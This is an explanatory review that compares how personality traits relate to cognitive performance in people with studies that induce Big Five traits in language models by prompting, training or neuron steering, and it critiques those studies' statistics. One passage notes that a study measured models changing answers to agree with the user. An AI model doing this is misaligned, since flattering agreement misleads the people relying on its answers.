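| Anna | 2, 52 | 3, 50 | 4, 48 |
| Ben | 4, 62 | 5, 60 | 6, 58 |
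| Clara | 6, 72 | 7, 70 | 8, 68 |

Clara is the most curious and scores highest, perhaps because she has learned more over the years. But on days when any of the three feels unusually curious, their mind wanders and their score drops. A psychologist who tested everyone on day 2 would find that people score 5 points higher for each extra point of curiosity. The psychologist would expect Anna to score 55 if her curiosity rose from 3 to 4, but Anna actually scores 48.

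When researchers test each person once, the correlation they get mixes the two patterns:

r = r_b × √(b₁b₂) + r_w × √((1 − b₁)(1 − b₂))

Here r_b is the correlation between people's long-run averages, and r_w is the typical correlation within a person over time. The term b₁ is the share of the trait's variation that comes from lasting differences between people, and b₂ is the same share for the test.

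Two studies give rough values for these shares. Ferguson, Pasquini and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Personality in Daily Life*, asked 86 older adults about their extraversion and neuroticism every day for a median of 17 days. Differences between people accounted for 58% of the variation in daily extraversion and 73% in daily neuroticism. In a study of daily changes in mood and test scores, von Stumm (2016) tested 98 people on five consecutive days. Differences between people accounted for 86.5% of the variation in working memory scores, and variation within people accounted for the other 13.5%.

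With those shares for neuroticism and working memory, the formula becomes r = .79 × r_b + .19 × r_w. Even a within-person correlation of −.30 would change r by only about .06. An ordinary study with one test session therefore provides very little evidence about what happens when the same person becomes more or less neurotic.

On cognitive tests, the pattern across people can differ from the pattern within a person over time. In *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020) used data from a Berlin study in which 101 adults aged 20 to 31 did nine tasks on about 100 days. Across people, perceptual speed had a correlation of .27 with general ability. Within people, after the team removed gradual changes such as practice gains, the average correlation was −.06.

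The team also tried to predict each person's good and bad days on one task from their results on the other eight. For almost all the tasks, predictions based on correlations across people were no more accurate than the person's own average. If correlations across people can't predict daily changes on one memory or speed test from results on others, there is little reason to trust them for daily changes in a trait.

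### Good days and bad days

Studies that track test scores over days mostly measure mood and motivation, not Big Five traits. Mood is a reasonable proxy for part of neuroticism and part of extraversion, because neurotic people are prone to low mood and many extraversion questionnaires include items on cheerfulness.

Von Stumm reviewed four earlier samples and found a link between mood and test scores in two. In one of these, the Berlin sample, people did worse on a spatial working memory task on days when they felt worse, had less motivation or found it harder to concentrate. The task showed a series of dots on a grid, and people had to say whether each dot was in the same place as the dot three steps earlier. *Daily Fluctuations in Positive Affect Positively Co-Vary with Working Memory Performance* (2014) found that the same people did better on verbal and spatial memory tasks, but not numerical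 ones, on days when they felt happier than usual. In the other sample with a link, numerical memory did vary with mood, so the two samples differ in which tasks were linked to mood.

The effects in the Berlin sample were small. Negative mood accounted for about 2% of the day-to-day variation in accuracy on the dot task, and motivation for about 8%. Mood no longer had a clear link with accuracy once the analysis included motivation, so people may have done worse on days when their mood was worse mainly because they were less motivated. How someone felt on one day didn't predict their accuracy at the next session.

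The link between mood and working memory also varies from person to person. *Momentary Working Memory Performance is Coupled with Different Dimensions of Affect* (2019) sorted children into four groups by how their working memory changed with their mood. In one group it changed comparatively little, while in the others it changed more with bad mood, with feeling energetic, or with both. An average effect within people can therefore be wrong for many individuals, as can a correlation across people.

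These studies are better evidence about the effect of changing a trait than a single test session is, but they are still correlational. A bad night's sleep could lower both mood and memory, in which case cheering someone up wouldn't restore their memory score.

### Introverts acting like extraverts

Researchers can avoid this problem by running experiments. They assign some introverts and extraverts to act extraverted for a while and others to act introverted, then compare how the two groups feel or perform.

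Gallagher, Fleeson and Hoyle (2011) proposed in *A self-regulatory mechanism for personality trait stability* that acting against one's usual traits takes extra effort or self-control, which would help explain why people return to their usual behavior. If so, acting either more or less extraverted than usual could leave someone with less capacity for a demanding task.

Zelenski, Santoro and Whelan (2012), in *Would introverts be better off if they acted more like extraverts?*, used the Stroop task to test whether acting out of character worsens performance. In this task people see a colour word such as "red" printed in blue and have to ignore the word and name the ink colour. Acting out of character led to poor performance only among extraverts who had to act introverted. Zelenski and colleagues suggest that acting extraverted improved the introverts' mood, which may have made up for the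 effort.

For example, suppose everyone would otherwise score 100, acting out of character lowers a person's score by 2 points, and acting extraverted raises anyone's score by 2 points.

| Person | Told to act extraverted | Told to act introverted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extravert | 100 + 2 = 102 | 100 − 2 = 98 |
| Introvert | 100 + 2 − 2 = 100 | 100 |

Introverts score the same either way, while extraverts lose 4 points by acting introverted. This matches the pattern in the experiment, but other explanations are possible. For example, extraverted behaviour may have no benefit, and staying quiet may just be harder for a talkative person than talking is for a quiet one.

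Later research gives less support to the idea that acting out of character is generally taxing. *Is There a Price to Pretending?* (2026) reports that some studies find it taxing, but substantially more find no such effect, or even find benefits from acting more extraverted or conscientious. Few of these experiments provide much evidence about ability, however. According to *Trait agreeableness moderates the relationship between induced state agreeableness and feeling states*, such experiments have largely manipulated extraversion and measured wellbeing.

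Acting experiments also change behaviour only briefly. *Within-Individual Variation in Cognitive Performance Is Not Noise* describes a personality trait as a person's average behaviour over time, and an hour of unusual behaviour barely changes that average. If openness improves vocabulary through years of reading, an hour of acting open should not add any words. These experiments can therefore detect only the immediate effects of a behaviour, such as better concentration or more willingness to guess.

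### Programmes that change traits

Lasting change in a trait seems possible and might have larger effects. Najström and colleagues cite studies in which coaching and methods based on psychotherapy were associated with changes in conscientiousness, extraversion and neuroticism. One theory is that people repeat a new behaviour until it becomes a habit and changes how they see themselves.

To test whether openness improves ability, researchers could make a randomly chosen group more open and see whether their test scores rise. In 2024, *The relationship between personality and cognition in older adults* still listed this as a task for future research. One practical obstacle is sample size. Suppose a programme raised openness by half a standard deviation and the whole correlation of .26 came from openness improving ability. Ability would then rise by .13 standard deviations, or about 2 IQ points.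 To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small, researchers would need about 1,900 people, half of them in a control group. They might also have to wait years for the extra reading to have an effect.

### Training that raised openness

The best-known experiment on traits and ability tested whether training an ability changes a trait, not the reverse. Jackson, Hill and colleagues (2012), in *Can an old dog learn (and want to experience) new tricks?*, gave older adults 16 weeks of training in inductive reasoning and weekly crosswords and Sudoku. They measured openness four times over 30 weeks. Medical Xpress' *Enhancing cognition in older adults also changes personality* (2012) reports 183 participants and 131 waiting-list controls. The participants were about 75 on average, and those whose reasoning improved showed a "moderate but significant" rise in openness.

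Something other than better reasoning may have raised the participants' openness. The pooled correlation between openness and inductive reasoning is .20. Even if that correlation arose entirely because better reasoning increases openness, a programme that improved reasoning by half a standard deviation would raise openness by only .10 standard deviations, which is less than most psychologists would call moderate. Months of puzzles may have given participants a new hobby, or led them to describe themselves as people who enjoy puzzles. The people on the waiting list had no comparable activity, so comparing the two groups can't rule out either explanation.

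*Long-term effects of an extensive cognitive training on personality development* (Sander, Schmiedek and colleagues, 2017) found no lasting effect on openness. The 204 trained participants were the younger adults from the Berlin study and a group aged 65 to 80. Each had done about 100 daily sessions of memory and speed tasks, while a control group of 86 people did no training. Two years later, the trained group's openness had changed by 0.05 standard deviations less than the controls', with a 95% confidence interval from 0.27 less to 0.17 more.

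That interval rules out a large lasting increase but not one of .10, so the study can't exclude the effect we would expect from the ordinary correlation. It also differs from the earlier experiment in several ways. The Berlin participants practised memory and speed rather than reasoning, although the younger ones did improve at reasoning. The researchers set the difficulty of the tasks once, at the start, so the work may have stopped being challenging. They also didn't measure openness again until two years later, so it could have risen during the training and then fallen back.

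The one clear difference was unexpected. Conscientiousness rose by about 0.41 standard deviations in the control group and by 0.24 less in the training group (interval 0.05 to 0.43). Sander and colleagues want this replicated before anyone draws conclusions from it, which is sensible because they tested five traits and 13 narrower scales, so about one significant result would be expected by chance. They also filled the training group before the control group, so assignment wasn't fully random.

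### Genes that affect both

Genes may be one shared cause. *Heritability estimates of the Big Five personality traits* (Power and Pluess, 2015) reports that twin studies attribute 40% to 60% of the differences in Big Five traits to genes. In the paper's own sample of 5,011 European adults, common genetic variants accounted for 21% of the differences in openness and 15% in neuroticism, though both estimates had a standard error of 8 percentage points.

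A genetic correlation measures how much the genetic variants associated with higher scores on one trait are also associated with higher scores on another. Londono-Correa, de la Fuente and colleagues (2025), in *Crystallized and fluid cognitive abilities have different genetic associations with neuropsychiatric disorders*, estimated these correlations from large genetic studies of people of European ancestry. They first removed the genetic influences that acquired knowledge shares with fluid ability and reaction time. Openness had a genetic correlation of .47 (interval .38 to .55) with the remaining influences on knowledge, but close to none with fluid ability. Conscientiousness had a genetic correlation of .21 with the influences on education that the cognitive tests didn't capture.

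The genetic results resemble the ordinary correlations, in which openness correlates more with knowledge than with fluid ability, and conscientiousness more with grades than with test scores. *Cognitive Capacity Genome-Wide Polygenic Scores Identify Individuals with Slower Cognitive Decline* reports that people whose genes predict higher cognitive capacity tend to be more open. Some of its genetic scores were also associated with lower neuroticism.

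The part of an ordinary correlation that comes from shared genetic influences is

√(h₁² × h₂²) × r_g

where h₁² and h₂² are the shares of the differences in each trait due to genes, and r_g is the genetic correlation. If genes account for half the differences in both openness and knowledge, this gives .50 × .47 = .24. That is nearly as large as the observed correlation of .26 between intellectual curiosity and knowledge. If the share is 21% for both, the result is only .10. These are rough figures, because the .47 applies only to the part of knowledge that is genetically separate from reasoning and speed.

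Even the higher figure would leave open whether raising openness increases knowledge. Genes associated with both curiosity and a large vocabulary might make people curious, which leads them to read more and learn more words. Making someone more curious would then increase their vocabulary. But the genes might instead affect curiosity and memory for words separately, in which case making someone more curious wouldn't increase their vocabulary.

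Researchers can sometimes tell these cases apart by using genetic variants as a natural experiment, since people don't choose their genes. This requires many variants that reliably affect the trait and don't affect ability by another route. *A genome-wide investigation into the underlying genetic architecture of personality traits* pooled data from 237,390 to 682,688 people per trait and found 208 locations in the genome linked to neuroticism, but only 7 for openness and 2 for conscientiousness. The method is therefore most promising for neuroticism, whose correlation with ability is very small.

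### How much of the human record is about interventions

Very little of the human evidence comes from interventions. None of the 60,690 correlations that Stanek and Ones pooled comes from changing someone's trait. The experiments that change something related to a trait and then measure performance mostly concern neuroticism, by making people anxious, or extraversion, by asking people to act extraverted or introverted. Both kinds change a temporary state rather than a lasting trait.

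Openness has the largest correlation with ability, but the best-known experiment on it tested whether training affects openness rather than whether openness affects performance. Experiments on conscientiousness and agreeableness have mainly measured how people feel.

Inducing a trait in a language model is an intervention, so these few experiments are a closer human comparison than the much larger number of correlational studies. Prompting a model to be open is like telling a person to act open for an hour. The prompt can change how the model approaches a question, but it doesn't add the years of reading that may explain why open people know more.

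## How language-model studies induce traits and compare the results with people

Researchers can raise a trait in a language model, lower it again, and give the model the same test each time, which nobody can do with a person. In April 2026, Chen and colleagues induced high and low levels of each Big Five trait in small models, tested the models on six benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), and compared the effects with the human findings. They reported that 14 of 19 effects had the same direction as in people. Results from studies that induced traits in other ways conflict with theirs, and with each other, on several traits.

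### Ways to give a model a trait

The simplest way to induce a trait is with a prompt. *BIG5-CHAT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) told a model that it was a person with, for example, high or low openness. Longer prompts describe how such a person behaves or give examples of what they might say.

Training changes the model itself. Supervised fine-tuning teaches it to reproduce example replies that express the trait. Preference training uses pairs of replies, such as one from an open speaker and one from a closed-minded speaker, and teaches the model to favour one of them.

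Researchers can also change a model's internal activity while it writes, without changing the prompt or retraining the model. The model represents text as long lists of numbers, which pass through a series of processing stages called layers. Adding the right amounts to some of those numbers can make the output sound more anxious or sociable.

*Psychological Steering in LLMs* (Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues, 2025) compared these approaches in four models, for both emotions and traits. Prompting worked most consistently. Changing a model's internal activity gave finer control over intensity but could make the writing much less fluent. When the team pushed an 8-billion-parameter Llama model hard toward an emotion at every layer, 92% of its open-ended answers expressed the emotion, but its fluency fell from 5.0 to 2.4 on a five-point scale. A prompt with examples reached 87% with a fluency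 of 4.6. The team further analysed only methods with a fluency of at least 4, because it regarded a general breakdown as a failure of the method rather than a psychological effect.

The result also depends on how researchers test for the trait. In the same study, models trained to be extraverted or introverted gave convincing answers to a multiple-choice questionnaire but differed less in their open-ended answers and writing style.

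### Finding and changing trait neurons

Chen and colleagues changed internal activity with a method from *Neuron-based Personality Trait Induction in Large Language Models* (Deng, Tang and colleagues, 2024). A neuron here is a small unit inside the model that computes one number for each token (a word or piece of a word), and it counts as active when that number is above zero.

To find the neurons linked to agreeableness, Deng and colleagues have the model answer thousands of questions about everyday dilemmas, such as whether to lend a friend money set aside for a holiday. The model answers under a prompt that describes an agreeable person and under one that describes a disagreeable person. For each neuron, the team then calculates

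δ = share of tokens with the neuron active in agreeable answers − the same share in disagreeable answers

A neuron that is active for 60% of tokens in agreeable answers and 35% in disagreeable ones has δ = .25. The team keeps neurons with δ above .10 or below −.10, about 20,000 of them in Llama-3-8B.

The team then drops the personality prompt. To make the model agreeable, it switches off the neurons linked to disagreeableness and adds a boost to those linked to agreeableness:

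boost = 1.4 × *a* / (1 + e^(−10(δ − .15)))

Here *a* is a value that the neuron normally exceeds for only 5% of tokens. The boost is about 1.02 × *a* for δ = .25 and 0.60 × *a* for δ = .12. The neurons most closely linked to the trait therefore often take values they would otherwise rarely reach. To make the model disagreeable, the team swaps the two groups. It chose a multiplier of 1.4 because larger values made the writing noticeably less fluent than ordinary prompting did.

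Deng and colleagues asked ChatGPT to grade how strongly the answers expressed each trait. The grades for the high and low settings add up to at most 10. The neuron method averaged 9.43, compared with 8.39 for a single-adjective prompt and 9.61 for fine-tuning.

### The models, the benchmarks and the predictions

Chen and colleagues list eight models: Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and five sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training). All are small and far behind the leading models of late 2026, so the results may not apply to current systems. Deng and colleagues checked that the method induces the traits in the four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues rely on that check and report none for the other four.

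| Benchmark | What it tests | Questions | Scores without steering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IFEval | Following checkable instructions | 541 | 20% to 48% |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic knowledge | 12,032 | 14% to 63% |
| GPQA | Expert-level science | 448 | 23% to 31% |
| BBH | A mixture of hard reasoning tasks | 6,511 | 12% to 78% |
| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | 756 | 37% to 63% |
| GSM8K | Mathematics word problems | 1,319 | 14% to 90% |

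GPQA was too hard for these models. Guessing among its four options would score 25% on average, and the smallest model scored 30.1% and the largest 31.5%. Changes in their scores may therefore have little to do with knowledge.

Each model answered the same questions without steering and under ten settings, high and low for each trait. The models always chose the most likely next token, so random sampling can't explain a change in score. The steering must have caused the change, but it could also affect performance in ways unrelated to the trait.

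For the comparison with people, Chen and colleagues predicted that high openness would help cognitive flexibility, high conscientiousness would help goal-directed work, and high neuroticism would hurt performance. They expected extraversion to help with "approach-oriented" tasks and the effect of agreeableness to depend on the task. They don't say which of the six benchmarks are approach-oriented, so the extraversion prediction is hard to test.

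### Large gaps for openness and extraversion

The polarity gap is a model's accuracy when induced to be high on a trait minus its accuracy when induced to be low on it. These are the averages across models and benchmarks, alongside Stanek and Ones's corrected human correlations with general mental ability:

| Trait | Average polarity gap (points) | Average size of gap, ignoring sign | Gaps with the same sign as the average | Human ρ |
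| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Openness | +11.17 | 11.96 | 90.5% | .26 |
| Extraversion | +10.42 | 11.70 | 90.5% | −.02 |
| Agreeableness | +6.50 | 8.06 | 73.8% | −.01 |
| Conscientiousness | +5.82 | 6.31 | 88.1% | .01 |
| Neuroticism | −1.86 | 4.00 | 57.1% | −.08 |

Openness has the largest effect in both models and people. Extraversion matters almost as much as openness in the models but has practically no average link with ability in people. Neuroticism has the second-strongest link in people but the weakest effect in the models.

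A positive gap means that the high setting scored better than the low one, even if both lowered performance. In the four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, all ten settings raised average IFEval scores, by 10.9 to 15.1 points, and all ten lowered BBH scores. Introversion lowered the BBH average the most, by 39.5 points, from about 62% to about 22%. Extraversion's gap on BBH is positive because extraversion lowered scores less than introversion did.

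When both poles of every trait move a score in the same direction, the cause is probably something all ten settings share, such as the disturbance of thousands of neurons. A useful control would alter the same number of randomly chosen neurons by the same amounts. If that also lowered BBH scores, the drop would have little to do with personality. Chen and colleagues report no such control and no check on fluency, and they don't say how strong the steering was.

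Traits that the method induces more strongly also don't have larger effects on performance. In Deng and colleagues' grading, openness was the least strongly expressed trait in three of the four models, and neuroticism was the most strongly expressed in three. Yet in Chen and colleagues' study, openness had the largest effect on performance and neuroticism the smallest. If the traits themselves caused the changes, one might expect a more strongly expressed trait to have a larger effect, although some traits could be more relevant to the tests.

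The effects also varied with model size. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the effects on BBH and GSM8K peaked at 7 billion parameters and fell close to noise at 14 billion, while the effects on IFEval stayed high at every size. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models reason more robustly, so personality doesn't easily disturb their reasoning. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from a single 14-billion-parameter model.

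### Choosing a personality for each question

Chen and colleagues also tried to use the effects to improve accuracy. For each new question to Llama-3-8B, their system finds the most similar earlier question and recommends every personality setting under which the model answered it correctly. They report accuracy of 78.7% on MuSR, compared with 54.1% for the best single setting, and 52.3% on GPQA, compared with 42.0%.

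These comparisons are unfair because the system gets credit if any of the recommended settings answers correctly. If two settings were each right 54% of the time and made their mistakes independently, at least one would be right 1 − .46² = 79% of the time. That matches the MuSR result, even if the system has no skill in choosing settings. The MuSR test also had only 75 questions.

On BBH, MuSR and GSM8K, Llama's score in its best single setting equals its score without steering, so no induced personality improved the model on those three benchmarks.

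### The same model with a much higher starting score

Deng and colleagues had already tested their neuron method on Llama-3-8B with IFEval. Eight of the ten trait settings lowered the strict score. The other two, high conscientiousness and low openness, raised it by 0.4 and 0.1 points.

Without steering, Llama-3-8B scored 75.8% on strict IFEval in Deng and colleagues' study but only 39.9% in Chen and colleagues'. This difference is hard to explain even if one team counted individual demands and the other counted whole prompts. If every prompt had three demands, the most that IFEval uses, and the model met each one independently 75.8% of the time, it would still satisfy .758³ = 44% of the prompts.

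The best personality setting in Chen and colleagues' study raised Llama's IFEval score to 62.5%, 13 points below Deng and colleagues' score without any steering. Chen and colleagues' set-up, such as their prompt format, may have lowered the starting score. Steering could then have partly corrected that problem, whatever the trait. Until someone explains the difference, the IFEval gains are poor evidence that personality helps a model follow instructions.

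### Checking the 14 of 19

Chen and colleagues report an overall directional consistency with people of 73.68% (14 of 19 comparisons). By trait, they report 87.5% for openness, which they describe as 7 of 8 benchmarks, 87.5% for conscientiousness and 57.1% for neuroticism. However, the paper describes only six benchmarks, too few for any trait to have a rate of 87.5% or 57.1%.

The rates for individual traits don't add up to the total of 14 matches in 19 comparisons either. If openness and conscientiousness each matched on 7 of 8 comparisons, they would account for all 14 matches, leaving neuroticism with three comparisons and no matches. But neuroticism's rate of 57.1% requires at least 4 matches in 7 comparisons, which would bring the total to 18 of 23, or 78%.

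The percentages of gaps with the same sign are consistent with 42 comparisons per trait, or seven models on six benchmarks, although the paper lists eight models. For openness, conscientiousness and neuroticism, the average gap has the predicted sign, so these percentages also show how often the prediction held. That was 38 of 42 comparisons for openness, 37 for conscientiousness and 24 for neuroticism, or 99 of 126 (79%) in total. The April 2026 version doesn't explain how it got 19 comparisons from these results, so the headline figure needs a correction or an explanation before anyone relies on it.

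The paper also uses some of its psychological sources loosely. It gives a correlation of about .35 between openness and intelligence, but the meta-analysis it cites, by Anglim and colleagues, reports .20. It also cites Fleming and colleagues' study of executive functions for the claim that conscientiousness predicts academic performance. That claim is true, but these benchmarks are more like ability tests than school grades, so a conscientious model that scores higher on BBH fits the paper's prediction but not the human results on ability tests.

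### Traits learned from Facebook posts

Li and colleagues wanted models to learn personality from how people write. They took 846,304 Facebook posts by people with Big Five scores, and labelled the top third on each trait as high and the bottom third as low. For each trait, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to continue posts in either the high or the low style.

They then used these small models to influence the replies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model in 10,000 social scenarios. At each step, they added half of the small model's score for every possible next token to the large model's score. They trained the large model on the resulting 100,000 short dialogues by fine-tuning or preference training.

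The team tested the results on eight benchmarks covering truthfulness and social, mathematical, commonsense and general reasoning. The table gives the polarity gaps calculated from the team's overall averages, alongside those from the two neuron studies. The figures for Deng and colleagues are averages across GSM8K, strict IFEval and a commonsense test.

| Trait | Chen and colleagues: neurons | Deng and colleagues: neurons | Li and colleagues: prompt | Li and colleagues: fine-tuning | Li and colleagues: preference training |
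| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Openness | +11.2 | +0.7 | +0.3 | +1.6 | −1.7 |
| Conscientiousness | +5.8 | +1.6 | +6.0 | +4.0 | +10.9 |
| Extraversion | +10.4 | −0.1 | +1.2 | −1.1 | −12.7 |
| Agreeableness | +6.5 | +1.7 | +3.1 | +3.2 | −1.6 |
| Neuroticism | −1.9 | −3.4 | −12.7 | −2.5 | −20.6 |

The teams used different benchmarks and models, so the sizes of their effects aren't strictly comparable. But the method of inducing a trait can evidently matter more than the trait itself. Li and colleagues used the same model and benchmarks for all three of their methods, and the extraversion gap still ranged from +1.2 to −12.7.

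Only conscientiousness and neuroticism have the same sign in every column. The neuroticism result has the same direction as in people, but the conscientiousness result has no counterpart in human ability scores. Models may be reproducing a stereotype in which careful people get things right and anxious people get confused. Deng and colleagues' reading of the answers fits this explanation. They describe the conscientious model's answers as giving detailed reasons and the neurotic model's answers as sounding anxious and unsure.

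Li and colleagues conclude that high conscientiousness, high agreeableness, low extraversion and low neuroticism improve reasoning, and that this agrees with research on people. Chen and colleagues also report agreement with people, but they predicted that high extraversion would help. In people, the average correlation between extraversion and cognitive performance is near zero, which fits neither view. Li and colleagues cite Ackerman and Heggestad's meta-analysis as evidence that extraversion impairs reasoning, but it found a slightly positive correlation.

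Fine-tuning also raised the average score at both poles of every trait, from 54.5% to between 56.9% and 61.2% across the ten fine-tuned versions. Much of the gain came from commonsense questions, where scores rose from 53.7% to between 73% and 80%. Short social dialogues are unlikely to have taught the model that much common sense, but they may have changed how it presented its answers.

Differences in how much the models write could explain some of the other results. A language model often solves a problem more accurately when it writes out the steps. When Li and colleagues prompted their model to be introverted, it averaged 33.4% on mathematics, compared with 56.6% when prompted to be extraverted. An introverted model may write less of its working, which could also help explain why introversion lowered BBH scores so much. But after preference training, the introverted model scored slightly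 higher than the extraverted one on mathematics (62.7% to 59.7%), so this can't explain every result. Researchers could test this explanation by comparing answers of equal length.

### Extraversion in eleven retrained models

In *Experiences Build Characters*, Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026) continued the original training of Llama-3-8B on different kinds of text, such as legal cases, classic literature or programming forums, without aiming for particular traits. They gave each of the 11 resulting versions a Big Five questionnaire and two tests of academic knowledge, MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro. Because the study compares these versions with one another, it is closer to the correlational research on people than to an experiment.

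On MMLU-Pro, extraversion correlated .43 with scores in science and technology and .48 with scores in social science. On the easier MMLU, the correlation was only about .13. Wang and colleagues suggest that extraverted models write more and so reason through more steps.

But these correlations depend on one model, the original Llama-3-8B, which had the highest extraversion score (3.33 out of 5) and the best results in 11 of the 14 subject areas across the two tests. With the original model included, recalculating from the published scores gives almost exactly the reported correlations. Without it, the correlation falls to −.06 for science and technology and .11 for social science. The extra training probably reduced most versions' general knowledge, and it also happened to lower their extraversion scores.

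Even with all 12 models, a correlation of .43 has a 95% confidence interval from about −.19 to .80. Wang and colleagues also claim that weaker social traits help with complex reasoning (a "suppression advantage"), but this is hard to reconcile with the positive correlations they report for extraversion on the harder test.

### Self-descriptions and behaviour

Several of these studies use questionnaires to show that a model has a trait. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's questionnaire answers predict its behaviour. They gave 12 models questionnaires on the Big Five and self-regulation, then measured five kinds of behaviour: risk-taking in a card game, social bias, how well confidence matched accuracy, how consistent that confidence was when the model reviewed its answers, and changing an answer to agree with the user.

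The team based its predictions about the traits' effects on research on people. For example, it expected extraverts to take more risks, people with good self-regulation to take fewer risks and stereotype less, and agreeable people to be more likely to go along with others. These predictions concern behaviour rather than ability, and the team treated some of the links as unclear.

Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those had the expected direction, against 50% by chance. Among all links with a clear expected direction, the share that matched it ranged from 45% for neuroticism to 62% for agreeableness. Larger models tended to match more often, with 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3-235B, though only Qwen3-235B was clearly above chance. More capable models might therefore behave more consistently with their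 self-descriptions, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

Han and colleagues also prompted the models to adopt an agreeable persona, then tested how well a model's answers predicted whether it had received the persona. With one version of the prompt, each additional standard deviation of self-rated agreeableness multiplied the odds that the model had received the persona by about 52 (e^3.95). Each additional standard deviation of agreeing with the user multiplied those odds by only 1.03 (e^0.03). One of the three prompting methods produced a significant change in behaviour, but it was much smaller than the change in self-description. A self-regulation persona likewise changed the questionnaire answers but had no detectable effect on risk-taking.

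This study is evidence against relying on a questionnaire alone to show that a trait has changed. Prompts can still affect performance. Li and colleagues' prompts changed mathematics scores by more than 20 points for three of the traits.

Han and colleagues suggest that changing a model's internal activity might affect behaviour more deeply. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, did this in an 8-billion-parameter model and reached a much more optimistic conclusion. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal activity into many features, each ideally representing one idea. They looked for features that were active in descriptions of high-trait behaviour but not in matching descriptions of low-trait behaviour, then checked whether strengthening or weakening those features changed the model's writing.

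Zhang and colleagues chose one feature per trait. Turning the extraversion feature from low to high raised the share of extraverted answers on a personality test from 40% to 66%. The neuroticism feature raised neurotic answers from 10% to 44%, but the openness feature raised answers showing openness only from 52% to 54%. Nearly all the answers stayed usable, but with another steering method, only 14% were usable at the high neuroticism setting.

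The team then tested social skills and reported that the changes in scores agreed closely with research on people. The extraverted model scored higher than the introverted one on self-expression (52% to 41%) but lower on managing details (41% to 57%). High neuroticism lowered information-processing scores from 50% to 36%, while high conscientiousness raised them from 47% to 51%. The tests were scenarios about social behaviour, and the study used no general reasoning benchmark, so it can't settle the disagreement about whether extraversion helps models reason.

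The agreement with people is also less impressive than it sounds. The team presents selected skills for each trait and explains them afterwards with findings from psychology, which makes a match easier to find. Some tests are tiny. The organizational-skill scores for extraversion (36%, 55% and 64%) match 4, 6 and 7 correct answers out of 11. The paper also describes a pronounced improvement in creative skill from high openness, but the score was 63.33% both with the feature turned up and without steering.

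## How to use the human findings as a benchmark

Chen and colleagues counted a match whenever the setting they expected to score higher did so. That leaves no room for a prediction of no difference, which is what the human averages imply for most pairings of a trait with a test. A fairer comparison takes four steps:

1. Match each benchmark to the human ability it most resembles.
2. Look up the corrected correlation between that ability and each trait, with its 80% credibility interval.
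3. Turn the interval into a prediction. If it lies wholly above zero, the high setting should score better, and if it lies wholly below zero, the low setting should. If it includes zero and the average is within .10 of zero, expect little or no difference. Leave any other case unscored.
4. Write down how to score the results before testing any model.

The results that Stanek and Ones report without Project Talent give these predictions for the six benchmarks:

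| Benchmark | Closest human ability | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU-Pro, GPQA | Acquired knowledge | Positive (.23) | No difference (−.01) | No difference (.00) | No difference (.01) | Negative (−.10) |
| BBH | General mental ability | Positive (.26) | No difference (.01) | No difference (−.02) | No difference (−.01) | No difference (−.08) |
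| MuSR | General sequential reasoning | Positive (.31) | No difference (−.06) | No difference (−.06) | No difference (−.01) | No difference (−.09) |
| GSM8K | Quantitative reasoning | Unscored (.16) | No difference (−.05) | No difference (.00) | No difference (−.06) | No difference (−.08) |
| IFEval | None (research on care) | Unscored | Positive | Unscored | Unscored | Unscored |

Openness is not scored for GSM8K because its average is too large to call zero, but the results vary too much to call it positive (the interval runs from −.04 to .36). No ability test closely matches IFEval, and research on careful responding supports a firm prediction only for conscientiousness.

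Of the 25 scored predictions, 5 are positive, 2 are negative and 18 are "no difference".

The matching step leaves researchers a lot of freedom. GSM8K consists of school-level word problems, so a researcher could reasonably match it to acquired quantitative ability instead of quantitative reasoning. Neuroticism's correlation would then be −.18 (interval −.28 to −.08) and extraversion's −.09 (−.12 to −.06), and both predictions would change from "no difference" to negative. Matching GPQA to general science would change conscientiousness's correlation from −.01 to −.22. A researcher who chose the matches after seeing the results could make many of the results look human. Stanek's public database of correlations makes it easy to publish the predictions before seeing the results.

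### Choosing the scoring rule in advance

A prediction of no difference needs a margin, because two settings will almost never score exactly the same. The number of questions sets one lower limit on that margin. If two settings each average 29% on GPQA's 448 questions and their errors are independent, chance alone could separate their scores by about 6 points. On MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions, it could separate them by about 1 point. The real margins are usually smaller because both settings are tested on the same questions.

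The choice of margin affects how many of Chen and colleagues' average gaps across all benchmarks match the predictions for general mental ability. With a margin of 3 points, only openness and neuroticism match. With a margin of 6, conscientiousness (+5.8) also matches, and with a margin of 7, so does agreeableness (+6.5). Extraversion (+10.4) doesn't match under any of the three margins.

The total number of matches is also a poor score. Steering that did nothing would match all 18 predictions of no difference and none of the others, and score 72%. A better score is the average of the three hit rates for the positive, negative and "no difference" predictions. Steering that did nothing would then score (0 + 0 + 100) / 3 = 33%, as would steering that always favoured the high setting.

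*PTCBENCH* (2026) compared its results with human studies without a scoring rule. It gave the model GPT-OSS-120b contexts such as unemployment or divorce, which changed the model's measured traits, and then tested its reasoning on exam questions. The paper concludes that personality changes can help or hurt reasoning depending on the context and the traits, and that this agrees with human studies. That conclusion is so broad that almost any result would fit it. The paper also links stressful contexts to worse reasoning in its analysis but to better reasoning in its summary of the same finding.

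### Could luck explain 14 matches in 19?

If each of the 19 comparisons were an independent coin flip, the chance of 14 or more matches would be

(11,628 + 3,876 + 969 + 171 + 19 + 1) / 2¹⁹ = 16,664 / 524,288 ≈ 3.2%

The numbers in brackets count the ways to get exactly 14, 15, 16, 17, 18 and 19 matches. By the usual 5% standard, 14 of 19 looks better than luck.

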